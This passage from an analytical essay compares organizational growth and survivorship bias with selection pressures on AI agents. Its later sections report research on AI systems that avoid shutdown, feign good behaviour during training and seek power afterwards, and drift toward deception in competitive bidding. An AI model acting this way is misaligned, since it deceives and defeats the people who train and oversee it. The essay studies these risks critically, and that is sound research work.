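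Wilson thought agency heads value autonomy, meaning control over their own work without rivals or interference. A new task may threaten that autonomy, particularly if it is unlike the agency's main work, requires cooperation with another agency, or would divide the agency's supporters. An official who reasons this way will fight hard to keep other agencies out of the core mission but will gladly let them take on other tasks.

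Wilson chose his cases to illustrate a point, so we can't use them to estimate how often agencies refuse work. The FBI also grew a great deal under Hoover anyway. But the cases show that an agency can see a second mission as a burden. A college whose teachers, researchers and doctors already quarrel might refuse a fourth mission for the same reason.

They are less reassuring about power, because an agency that turns down money to avoid interference is still protecting its ability to do as it likes, much as resource dependence theory would predict. Growth would be a poor measure of that motive, since the agencies that care most about autonomy might grow more slowly than the rest.

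### A comparison that would isolate plurality

A test of whether having several missions causes growth would have to vary the number of missions while keeping demand, workload and control the same. For example, a state with 200 similar water districts could choose 100 by lot to run local parks as well. The other 100 would take on more water work that costs the same amount, so that workload and funding rose equally in every district. Otherwise, districts with parks might ask for more money just because they had more to do.

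The state also draws half of each group for a strict audit, in which inspectors check every claimed cost, and gives the rest a light one. After five years, a researcher compares how much each group has asked for beyond the cost of its work. Requests are a better measure than budgets, which also depend on what the legislature agrees to. If several missions create a demand of their own, districts with parks should ask for more even under a strict audit, because they have honest uses for the money and no need to hide them. If several missions merely make padding harder to detect, a strict audit should remove the difference. The requests might look like this, with invented numbers:

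| Requests above cost | Water only, strict audit | Water and parks, strict audit | Water only, light audit | Water and parks, light audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several missions create demand | 0% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Several missions only loosen control | 0% | 0% | 3% | 7% |

Under a light audit, the two theories predict the same numbers, so only the strictly audited districts can help distinguish between them. Most real universities and city governments are probably closer to the lightly audited case, since outsiders can't easily tell what good research or a safe neighborhood should cost.

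States rarely assign missions at random, but close votes can work nearly as well because places where a proposal barely passes tend to resemble places where it barely fails. *Property Tax Interaction Among Overlapping Local Jurisdictions* (Choi, 2019) uses referendums on school bonds to study how overlapping local governments affect each other's taxes. A researcher could do the same with votes on whether an existing district should take on a second service, if some of the districts had auditors strict enough to catch padding.

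## How survival makes organizations look expansive

If a state compared its water districts after five years and some had closed by then, it would probably measure only the ones still open. Survivorship bias could then make those districts look expansive even if none of them had tried to expand.

### Sixteen organizations and a coin

Suppose sixteen organizations each start with a budget of 2 units. Every year each one gains or loses 1 unit with equal chance, and it closes if its budget reaches 0. If the results match the odds exactly, the group develops like this:

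| Year | Closed so far | Budgets of those still open | Average of those still open | Average of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | sixteen with 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | eight with 1, eight with 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | eight with 2, four with 4 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | four with 1, six with 3, two with 5 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | five with 2, four with 4, one with 6 | 3.2 | 2 |

After four years, six of the sixteen organizations have closed. The ten survivors have an average budget of 3.2, up 60 percent from the 2 they started with. Half have grown and none has shrunk. But the average over all sixteen, counting the closed ones as 0, is still 2, because each year's gamble is fair.

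The survivors did grow, but that doesn't show that organizations of this kind tend to grow, or that these ten wanted to. The effect also gets larger with time. After twenty years, about 34 percent of such organizations would still be open, with an average budget of 5.9. After a century, 16 percent would still be open, with an average budget of 12.7.

### Luck that looks like strategy

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), by the economist Armen Alchian, makes the classic argument that success can look planned when it isn't. He argued that a market selects firms by their results, whatever their owners' motives or reasoning. A firm only needs some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and it can earn that by luck.

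Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, so soon only the drivers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise or efficient, although they were only lucky. Alchian wrote that survivors may seem to have adapted to their environment when really "the environment has adopted them." If the gasoline moves to another road, the pattern of travel changes too, even though no driver has changed course.

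A firm can also survive for a long time by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Alchian concluded that we can't judge the role of luck in a firm's hundred years in business until we know how many firms started.

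He didn't deny that people plan. He started from pure chance, then added imitation and trial and error. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the article, notes that evolutionary economists admire it and that mainstream economists value it as a defense of the idea that firms maximize profit. The article supports that idea only weakly, since a firm can survive on a small profit without having maximized anything.

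Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, applied the idea of selection to organizations in general. Most researchers at the time explained organizations by how they adapt. Hannan and Freeman thought strong inertia often keeps an organization's structure from changing, and they proposed studying competition and selection across whole populations instead.

Suppose a region has 50 clinics with 10 staff each and 50 with 30 each, so the average is 20. Over ten years, 30 of the small clinics and 10 of the large ones close. The average rises to 23.3, although no clinic has hired anyone. A researcher could discover this by looking up how many staff the surviving clinics had ten years earlier. Because the survivors among the sixteen organizations did grow, a researcher studying them would also have to find the ones that closed.

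### Why older organizations fail less often

New organizations usually fail more often than old ones. Old organizations may have learned something or made powerful friends, but the management scholar Daniel Levinthal showed in *Random Walks and Organizational Mortality* (1991) that chance could produce the same pattern. In his model, an organization's stock of resources moves up and down at random, as in the coin example, and the organization fails if the stock falls too low.

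In the coin example, 25 percent of the organizations close in the first two years. Of those still open, 16.7 percent close in the next two years, and the rate falls to 12.5 percent and then 10 percent in the following two-year periods. The older organizations are safer because a larger share of them have built up reserves, not because they have learned anything. An organization with a budget of 2 has a 25 percent chance of closing within two years whether it is new or a century old.

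If every organization instead starts with a larger budget of 4 units, none can close in the first three years. The risk of closure peaks in year six, at 6.7 percent of the organizations still open, and then falls slowly. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found a similar pattern among American federal agencies, whose risk of closure was highest about five years after they started.

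However, the resemblance doesn't show that chance closes agencies, because Carpenter and Lewis's model, which is built around what politicians learn from rare events, fits the same pattern. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* counts Levinthal's model among several that use chance to explain patterns researchers had credited to something systematic. Comparing organizations with equal resources would help tell the explanations apart. If the older ones still fail less often, differences in resources can't be the whole reason.

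### Businesses that opened in 1994

American employment records show nearly the same effect as the coin example. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 569,419 establishments opened that month, with an average of 7.3 jobs each. (An establishment is a single place of business, so one company may have several.) A year later, about 20 percent had closed, and the rest averaged 9.1 jobs. The total number of jobs had barely changed, so nearly all of the 25 percent rise in the average came from dividing about the same number of jobs among fewer establishments.

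By 2017 only 18 percent of the establishments were left. They had an average of 22.7 jobs, about three times the whole group's 1994 average of 7.3. But the group had lost 44 percent of its jobs, and its average had fallen to 4.1, counting the closed establishments as 0. Some of the survivors may also have been larger than average from the start, as in the clinic example, so even they may not have tripled in size.

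Economists have long known that closures can distort studies of growth. If small firms that shrink soon disappear, the small firms that remain will seem to grow unusually fast. This complicates any test of Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. In *Size and Growth of Japanese Plants*, Blonigen and Tomlin (2001) report that early tests gave mixed results and that several studies in the 1980s repeated them with corrections for firms that had left the sample.

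One of those studies, Evans (1987), found that older and larger manufacturing firms grew more slowly between 1976 and 1982. The correction made little difference to this result, which held under different assumptions about the firms that had disappeared. So small firms' faster growth probably wasn't just a product of survivorship. The slower growth of larger firms also counts a little against the idea that firms expand faster as they gain resources.

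Counting closures can change whether larger or smaller plants appear to grow faster. In *The Growth and Failure of U. S. Manufacturing Plants*, Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989) followed more than 200,000 plants that entered American manufacturing between 1967 and 1977. Among plants that stayed open, larger ones grew more slowly, but larger plants were also less likely to fail. When the economists combined growth and failure into one expected growth rate, larger plants had the higher rate among companies with several plants, while smaller plants still had the higher rate among companies with only one.

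It may seem odd that counting closures can reverse a comparison, but it is easy to produce with invented numbers:

| | 100 small plants | 100 large plants |
|---|---|---|
| Workers per plant at the start | 10 | 100 |
| Plants that close | 40 | 10 |
| Growth of each plant that stays open | +50% | +15% |
| Change in the whole group's workforce | −10% | +3.5% |

A study of only the surviving plants would find that small plants grow more than three times as fast as large ones, even though small plants as a group are losing workers.

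### How many agencies close

People often say that government agencies never die. The best-known support for this view is Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal* (1976), which found that only about 15 percent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) reached a very different answer. Of 426 federal agencies started between 1946 and 1997, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports.

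Several differences between the studies help explain the gap. Kaufman looked at two dates fifty years apart, so he missed any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Many agencies on his 1923 list must also have already survived the risky early years that Carpenter and Lewis identified. He included only agencies within executive departments, which may be better protected than independent ones.

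Kaufman counted 421 agencies across the two dates, 27 of which had closed. Dividing 27 by 421 gives a misleadingly low closure rate of 6 percent, since many of the 421 started after 1923 and are on the list only because they were still open in 1973.

Lewis also defines closure broadly, counting an agency as closed if its name, location and functions all change, even when its staff and some of its work carry on elsewhere. The Council on Economic Policy, for example, started in 1973 and became part of another body a year later. Glor's (2013) review of mortality studies found that average closure rates were highest in the American federal government, ahead of private firms. That surprising result may partly reflect how often the government reorganizes its agencies.

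When an agency closes and its work moves to another agency, the second agency grows. In 1994, Republicans in Congress promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department, including the Geological Survey and the National Biological Service. They closed the Biological Service the following year, but most of its staff and functions went to the Geological Survey, which therefore gained staff from a campaign to abolish it. If two agencies have budgets of $50 million each and one absorbs the other, the survivor's budget doubles while the government spends no more.

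But a high closure rate distorts growth figures only if the agencies that close grew less than the rest. If a lottery closed six of the sixteen organizations in the coin example, regardless of their budgets, we should expect the other ten to average 2, like the whole group.

Many closures of federal agencies seem to have had more to do with politics than with size. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about 67 percent higher when the sitting president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency started. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. The Eisenhower administration closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics after the bureau angered members of Congress with unwelcome predictions of cotton prices and offended Southern conservatives with a survey in Mississippi.

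By contrast, an agency's starting budget had no clear effect on its risk of being closed. Neither did having a separate line in the federal budget, which Lewis used as a rough sign of size. Carpenter and Lewis found that closures were less likely when deficits were high, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to eliminate agencies as it does firms. None of these measures shows how much an agency had grown since it started, but the findings give little reason to think that survivorship greatly exaggerates the growth of federal agencies.

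### How much growth closures can explain

Closures can raise the survivors' average size by only a limited amount, even when the smallest organizations always close first. If the average over the whole original group hasn't risen, counting closed organizations as 0, the survivors' average can be at most the original average divided by the share still open.

| Share still open | Largest rise in the average that closures alone can produce |
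|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 85% (Kaufman's agencies after fifty years) | 18% |
| 62.5% (the coin example after four years) | 60% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 33.6% (the 1994 establishments after ten years) | 198% |

For Kaufman's agencies, the limit is about 0.3 percent a year. If agencies typically grew faster than that, something else must have made them grow.

Survivorship is a poor explanation for the growth of public universities and city governments, because few large ones close in any decade. Even if 5 percent did, dropping them from the average budget would raise it by at most about 5 percent. The University of California's revenue doubled in ten years. For closures alone to make doubling typical, at least half of all large public universities would have had to close.

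The limit applies to the average of a group, not to a single organization picked because it had grown. Alchian pointed out that if enough people bet at random on a day of eight horse races, somebody will pick all eight winners. Similarly, one of the sixteen organizations in the coin example triples its budget in four years by luck. Citing the University of California because it is unusually large and successful can mislead people even if no university ever closes.

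### When selection favors ambition

The selection effects described so far only distort what an observer sees, but selection could also make ambitious organizations more common. If organizations that really pursue growth are more likely to survive, they will eventually make up a larger share of those left.

Suppose there are 100 ambitious organizations and 100 indifferent ones, all starting with 2 units. The indifferent ones gain or lose a unit each year with equal chance, as before. The ambitious ones lobby and raise funds, which gives them a 60 percent chance of gaining a unit and a 40 percent chance of losing one. After twenty years we should expect roughly this:

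| | 100 indifferent | 100 ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Still open | 34 | 61 |
| Average budget of those still open | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average over all 100, counting closed ones as 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

Ambitious organizations were half the group at the start and are now nearly two thirds of the survivors. Someone who saw only the survivors would find that both kinds had grown a great deal, and might think they were all ambitious. Someone who also counted the closed organizations could tell the two kinds apart, because the average for the indifferent ones hasn't changed and the average for the ambitious ones has more than doubled.

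Survivorship can explain growth that nobody sought, but it can also favor organizations that do seek growth. Sceptics about the organizational precedent sometimes overlook the second possibility and conclude that organizations don't seek growth. If the surviving organizations do seek it, people who worry about power-seeking are right about how those organizations behave. They could still be wrong about the cause, since lobbying helped these organizations survive regardless of how many missions they had. Training or market competition might similarly favor ambitious AI agents, depending on what each rewards.

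Selection can also spread ambition through imitation. Alchian thought that managers who can't work out the best policy copy whatever successful firms have in common. Suppose the survivors in the coin example write in their memoirs that successful organizations expand. New managers who read this may then pursue growth deliberately, even though the survivors grew by luck. Alchian compared imitation to heredity because it lets a trait outlast the firm that first had it.

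It is unclear whether growth usually helps an organization survive. American firms that diversified in the 1960s and 1970s became takeover targets in the 1980s, so for a time selection worked against that kind of expansion. In government, Lewis's results suggest that a change in the party in power can affect an agency's survival more than its size does. The case that selection favors growth is probably strongest for small firms in competitive markets, where larger reserves help a business survive a bad year.

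### Organizations that lose a mission

Survivorship can also distort a comparison between organizations with one mission and organizations with several. Suppose eight organizations each run one program, and eight others each run three. Every program starts with a budget of 1. Over ten years, each program independently has an equal chance of doubling its budget or losing all of it. An organization closes when it has no programs left.

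If the results match the odds, four of the single-mission organizations close. Of the eight that started with three missions, one keeps all three, three keep two, three keep one and one closes. The apparent effect of having several missions now depends on when the researcher counts them:

| Organizations still open | One mission at the start | Three missions at the start | One mission today | Three missions today |
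|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 4 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Their total budget at the start | 4 | 21 | 13 | 3 |
| Their total budget today | 8 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| Growth | +100% | +14% | +8% | +100% |

When the researcher classifies organizations by the number of missions they started with, single-mission organizations seem to grow much faster. This is because an organization with one program must either double its budget or shut down, while one with three can survive a failure. If the researcher instead uses the number of missions they have now, three-mission organizations seem to grow much faster, because any that lost a program are no longer in that category.

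Every program faced the same odds, so neither difference shows that having several missions affects growth. Both differences disappear if the researcher groups organizations by their original missions and counts closed ones as having a budget of 0. The eight single-mission organizations then have a total budget of 8, and the eight with three missions have 24, as they did at the start. Someone who lists today's universities and checks how much they have grown is grouping them by their current missions, which in this example makes having several missions look like a cause of growth.

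## Whether training selects AI agents that expand

Ambitious organizations can become more common without anyone planning it, because they outlast the others. Some researchers expect selection to affect AI systems in the same way. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes living organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies as patterns that try to expand their own influence. Once such a pattern exists, it tends to gain influence, so it can dominate a large system unless something competes with it or suppresses it.

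Christiano thinks machine learning could produce such patterns too. Training searches through a vast number of policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation, and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence and understood its situation would score well, because a high score is a good way to get influence. He doesn't know how often training would find such a policy. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and fewer match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough for influence-seeking to help it score well. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

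*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a broader argument from evolution. Natural selection occurs, even without genes, whenever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers met these conditions when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's underlying technology. AI agents could meet them too, since they differ from each other, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers prefer some to others. Hendrycks expects selection to spread usefulness, but also self-preservation and power-seeking, whether or not any agent intends them.

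Neither argument depends on how many goals an agent has.

### What a market keeps and what training strengthens

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) considers the objection that people seek power because evolution often selected for it directly, and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith replies that power would be useful to AI systems anyway, and that some proposed training methods resemble evolution. He takes more seriously a version of the objection which says that developers, unlike evolution, can try to produce agents that don't seek power, and that this may not be very hard.

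A market isn't trying to either, and it differs from training at several steps:

| | Market | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Where differences come from | Founders, managers and luck | Variation in what a model does from one attempt to the next |
| What decides which ones continue | Whether income and savings cover the bills | A score from a grader, such as a person, an automatic test or another model |
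| What extra resources do | Pay for survival directly | Nothing, unless they raise the score |
| What carries over | The firm, with its money and its habits | The habits, but usually not the resources |

Spare cash at the end of a year makes a firm safer the next year, however the firm got it, but an AI agent normally loses its spare computing power when a training exercise ends. The exercise has a lasting effect only on the agent's habits, and the agent's score determines that effect.

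Suppose an agent has an allowance of computing time for a coding task. On each attempt it either stays within the allowance or takes extra, and the probability that it takes extra is p. A simple training method adjusts the agent's preference for taking extra after each attempt. If the agent took extra, its preference rises by the score times (1 − p). If it didn't, its preference falls by the score times p. (The preference here is the logarithm of the odds of taking extra, and real training would usually take smaller steps.)

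Let R₁ be the score when the agent takes extra and R₀ the score when it doesn't. The expected change in preference is then

p × (1 − p)R₁ − (1 − p) × pR₀ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀).

Take p = 0.1, with a score of 1.0 for attempts that use extra computing and 0.8 for the rest:

1. One attempt in ten takes extra and raises the preference by 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. This contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the average.
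2. The other nine attempts in ten each lower the preference by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. This takes 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 off the average.
3. The expected change is 0.09 − 0.072 = 0.018, which is also 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2.

One such change raises the probability of taking extra from 10 percent to about 10.2 percent. After about 67 of them, the agent would take extra half the time.

If both kinds of attempt score 0.8, each contribution is 0.072 and the expected change is zero. If the grader deducts 0.3 for exceeding the allowance, attempts that take extra score 0.7. The expected change is −0.009, so the habit weakens.

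In the formula, the number of changes needed also depends heavily on how often the agent already takes extra. If p starts at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the agent needs about 5,000 changes rather than 67 to reach one half. If it never takes extra, this kind of training has no such behavior to strengthen.

Selection among firms follows nearly the same formula. Suppose 10 percent of firms are ambitious, and ambitious firms leave an average of 1.0 successors each while the others leave 0.8. The ambitious share rises to 12.2 percent. The increase is again 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2, but now divided by the average number of successors, 0.82. Hendrycks is therefore right that the logic of selection isn't confined to biology. But money helps produce the difference of 0.2 in a market, whereas the difference in training depends on how someone designed the score.

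### When training would favor expansion

Training will strengthen an agent's habit of taking more resources than a task needs if the extra resources raise its score and the score leaves out enough of the drawbacks of taking them. The habit matters after training only if it carries over to new situations.

The first condition is often easy to meet because more computing time, more data or wider access to files helps with many tasks. It fails when a task has a natural limit. For example, an agent that has already passed every test can't improve its score with a second computer.

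Designers can easily leave the downsides of an agent's behavior out of its training reward. Hendrycks describes an agent that was meant to finish a boat race but earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, because none of that reduced its score enough to matter.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) gives a more direct example of what happens to computation use when it doesn't affect selection. In the experiments, each tiny language model produces a short program that builds and trains its successor, and errors in the program act as mutations. In one experiment, the models also carried instructions for a simple game, and Hintze selected only for the game score. The line of models played perfectly by step 107. But a mutation at step 2 had doubled the computation needed to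 make each copy, from 11.5 to 23.1 trillion operations, and selection did not remove it. In another line, where computation did affect selection, the computation per copy fell more than 20,000-fold.

The doubling was waste rather than power-seeking, since a faulty stopping rule caused the extra computation, which didn't improve the score. It also came from one mutation in one line of models, and Hintze's method selects among offspring instead of adjusting one model's preferences. Still, the two lines fit the formula well, since resource use fell sharply when it affected selection and could drift upward when it didn't.

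Drift is possible in ordinary training too. When both actions score 0.8, the average change in preference is zero, but each attempt still shifts the preference up or down, so an agent could by chance come to favor one action even though it scores no higher. Trainers often subtract the average score from each attempt's score before adjusting the agent, which would prevent these shifts in this example.

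Whether a habit carries over is harder to predict. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also came to treat collecting keys as a goal. In places with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. People worry that AI agents will treat resources in a similar way, since the keys were useful only for opening chests and the agent kept collecting them when they no longer helped. Thorstad points out that the agent was a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent may still make a mistake that it can explain, as people often do.

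A language model may also start this training with habits it learned from human writing. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that models in a simulated world showed survival-oriented behavior without being told to survive, and suggests that they absorbed it from human text. Such habits would raise the starting value of p in the formula. They would also make organizations relevant in a different way, because a model could learn to ask for a bigger budget by imitating the many managers who have written such requests. The paper's explanation is plausible, but finding the behavior in every model doesn't establish where it came from.

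Having several goals doesn't make much difference here by itself. Suppose a grader scores the coding agent on speed, accuracy and clarity and averages the three. If extra computing raises each score by 0.2, the average also rises by 0.2, as it would with one goal. Now suppose the grader scores only accuracy and staying within the allowance. Taking extra computing raises the first score by 0.2 and lowers the second by 0.3, so the average falls by 0.05 and training discourages it. This agent learns restraint because its second goal is to stay within the allowance, much as Thorstad's concern for other people keeps him from robbing a bank.

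Having several goals could still matter if the grader can't measure all of them. If an agent is scored on accuracy but not restraint, its training gives it no reason to learn restraint. The developer may believe the agent has both goals when training has given it only one.

### Equal scores for different reasons

An agent could also behave well in training and expand later. Ngo and colleagues argue that a capable system with unwanted goals would do what its supervisors want as long as it expected them to penalize anything else. The high scores it earned would then reinforce the unwanted goals behind its good behavior. After training, when it noticed that its situation had changed, it would seek power more openly.

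If this system behaves in training exactly like one that simply wants to do the task, the two get the same score. R₁ − R₀ is then zero, and training favors neither. Reinforcement would preserve the intended goals just as well as it preserves the unwanted ones. Which kind of system emerges therefore depends mostly on which arises first in training, and Christiano says he doesn't know how often each does.

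Christiano gives a reason why the scores might differ. A system that wants influence will try to work out what the grader rewards. If the system has only a rough idea of what its developers want, a slightly stronger desire for influence might therefore improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding of the task. Training could then increase that desire. He also warns that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting influence.

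This argument doesn't work for a simple system that can't reason about its own training. It also differs from the usual account of organizations, in which an ambitious firm survives because it has gained resources. The kind of system Christiano fears would get through training by waiting until later to seek resources, so a record of steady growth is a poor guide to such a system.

### What training leaves undecided

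Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to work out what a trained agent would do in a new situation. This is difficult because several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, developers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so the training fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call all the goals that fit an agent's training its training-compatible goal set, and they assume that the agent learns one of these at random.

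They then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Suppose carrying on means going to one of three rooms and staying there, and the agent's training involved none of these four outcomes. Its goal gives them the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and all 24 orders fit the training equally well.

The agent collects the value of shutting down once, but the value of a room at every step it spends there. If it gives the future almost no weight, it shuts down only when shutdown has the highest of the four values. That happens in 6 of the 24 orders, so it avoids shutdown in three quarters of them. If each step counts 90 percent as much as the one before, staying in a room is worth ten times the room's value. Even when shutdown is worth 4, staying in the best room is worth 3 × 10 = 30, so the agent never shuts down.

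In the general case, an agent that gives the future enough weight will avoid shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, where n is the number of places it can keep returning to. That share is at least 75 percent with three such places and at least 99 percent with 99. The proof swaps the value of shutdown with the value of each of those places, one at a time. This converts every goal that favors shutdown into n different goals that don't, all of which fit the training equally well.

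The method comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its goal can change its choices. Their results cover several ways of making decisions, some far from optimal, so the argument doesn't require a perfect planner.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope that others will relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks it at random from the goals that fit the training. They also assume that no value is negative, which rules out an agent that would rather stop than go on. Finally, they assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to anything it met in training. The proof needs this last condition because it can swap values only for outcomes that training didn't touch. If a developer had trained the agent to accept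 shutdown in the new situation, goals that led it to refuse would no longer fit the training.

Thorstad criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, but he thinks much of his criticism applies to later theorems built on the same model. His first objection is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as trying to disempower anyone. An agent might resist shutdown so it could keep drinking green tea or saving whales. For the same reason, Krakovna and Kramar's result doesn't show that an agent would gather money or computers.

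Thorstad's second objection is that the problem may be easy to fix. Suppose the developer replaces shutdown with what he calls Dreamland, which contains many connected, harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten rooms, the outside world has three, and the agent assigns values at random, the best room will be in Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. By the same kind of counting, most agents would choose to go there. Someone could reply that a sensible agent would treat the ten rooms as one because they are nearly alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but if it is right, counting outcomes is not a good way to predict what an agent would do.

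He also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearranged versions of it. The fact that most rearrangements would make it avoid shutdown matters only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it could, because they treat training as picking a goal at random. Their theorem follows from that assumption, but most of the disagreement is now about the assumption itself. Training probably doesn't favor all goals compatible with it equally. For example, an agent might more easily learn the simple goal of reaching the end of a level than a list of arbitrary values for thousands of unseen situations. Tarsney similarly argues that results which rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or surroundings give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

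The theorem is still useful because it shows that good behavior in training can fail to determine how an agent behaves elsewhere. It gives no reason to think that having several goals makes this problem worse, since the proof requires only a total value for each outcome, whether that total comes from one goal or the sum of five.

### Models that people choose to keep

Hendrycks's comparison with evolution is closer when developers and customers select among finished models. A company retires one model and bases the next on another. In Hendrycks's hypothetical example, one AI is easy to switch off, and another is so built into daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to stay in use, even if it never tried to make itself indispensable.

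Something like this happened to the model GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from its chatbot ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas to a newer model. Many users had also grown attached to GPT-4o, which had a reputation for flattering people.

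OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after bringing it back. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate how many people liked it, since only paying subscribers had got it back. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use it in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3. Developers could still use it through the company's API.

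The case shows that users' preferences can keep a model in service longer, but it is poor evidence of selection for expansion. Users valued GPT-4o's manner and the work they had built around it, not any tendency to gather resources, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model arranged its own return. OpenAI was also able to retire it again later. GPT-4o's manner may have outlasted the model. Techzine reports that the company considered users ready to move because of improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and those improvements may have copied what people had liked about GPT-4o.

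Buyers pay for the resources an agent uses, so they often have a reason to reject agents that use more than they need. Suppose one coding agent uses $1 of computing on each task and finishes 80 percent of them, while another uses $3 and finishes 84 percent. If each failure costs the buyer $20, the average cost of a task is $5 with the first agent and $6.20 with the second. If each failure costs $100, the averages are $21 and $19, and the buyer should prefer the second agent. Selection by buyers could therefore favor either kind of agent, depending on how much failure costs.

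But buyers can only discipline behavior they can see. Hendrycks worries that a company whose agent avoids getting caught breaking the law will beat a company whose agent never breaks it. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of this worry. They had agents built on six language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Another model played the client and chose a winner based on what the bidders said, without seeing what they could really do. After a session, each agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

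When the rules allowed deception, the agent built on the model Qwen went from winning 12 percent of its bids to 56 percent, and it made deceptive claims more often. Ying and colleagues also report that deceptive strategies worked in unfamiliar scenarios, where honest ones often failed. They conclude that competition makes agents drift toward deception.

The agents were deceptive from the start, which makes the drift less dramatic. In single-round bidding where the rules didn't mention deception, between 84 and 94 percent of sessions contained at least one falsehood. Each agent also revised its instructions only once, and nobody changed the underlying models, so this looks more like an agent learning from a loss than like selection over many generations. The study measured false claims, not attempts to gain resources, but it does show that clients may reward false claims when they can't check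 them.

Having several goals matters at this level if buyers care about more than they can check. A hospital may want a scheduling agent that is fast, fair to patients and careful with their records. If the hospital can compare agents only on speed, it will tend to choose ones that neglect fairness and privacy, and those agents may have wide access to records because access makes them fast. A hospital that could check all three would probably choose a more restrained agent. As with universities, the problem arises because some goals are easier to measure than others, which is more likely when there are more goals.

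### Agents that pay their own way

Selection would most closely resemble a market if agents rented their own computers with money they earned and copied themselves when they could afford to. Extra resources would then directly help an agent survive, as they do for the organizations in the coin example, even if no grader rewarded the agent for acquiring them.

Hintze's experiments suggest how such selection could work. In one, 100 tiny models each received the same amount of compute, and each used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. The share of a model's offspring that were exact copies of it rose from about 5.5 percent to 92 percent after 16 generations. The first mutation to spread through the population increased the compute needed to train each model from 15.6 to 18.5 trillion operations. It still spread because models that had it copied themselves much more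 accurately. Selection favored using more compute only because doing so led to more working descendants.

An earlier version of the experiment rewarded fast copying without checking that the copies worked. A mutant that barely trained its offspring soon supplied 99 of the 100 parents for the next generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out one generation later. Selection can spread a trait that then kills off the population, so we can't assume that agents under selection will keep growing.

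These models are far from being useful agents, and Hintze doubts that large ones will evolve the same way soon. A model that copies its own file makes an exact copy, so selection has no new differences to act on. Teaching a new model from scratch allows differences, but it is slow and loses much of the parent's ability. In Hintze's test with a small commercial model, a child that took about two days to train on a powerful rented processor recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. He estimates that making 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. He also expects that a large model spreading in secret would be easy to detect for anyone looking, because it would need so much computing.

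Selection may still be possible when a model is copied exactly, because the copies can have different instructions, tools and saved notes, and an agent could pass these on to the next copy. Selection could then favor some sets of notes over others while the model stayed the same. Hintze mentions a similar possibility, that a model could copy itself and then train the copy further on material it has inherited and changed, but he didn't test it.

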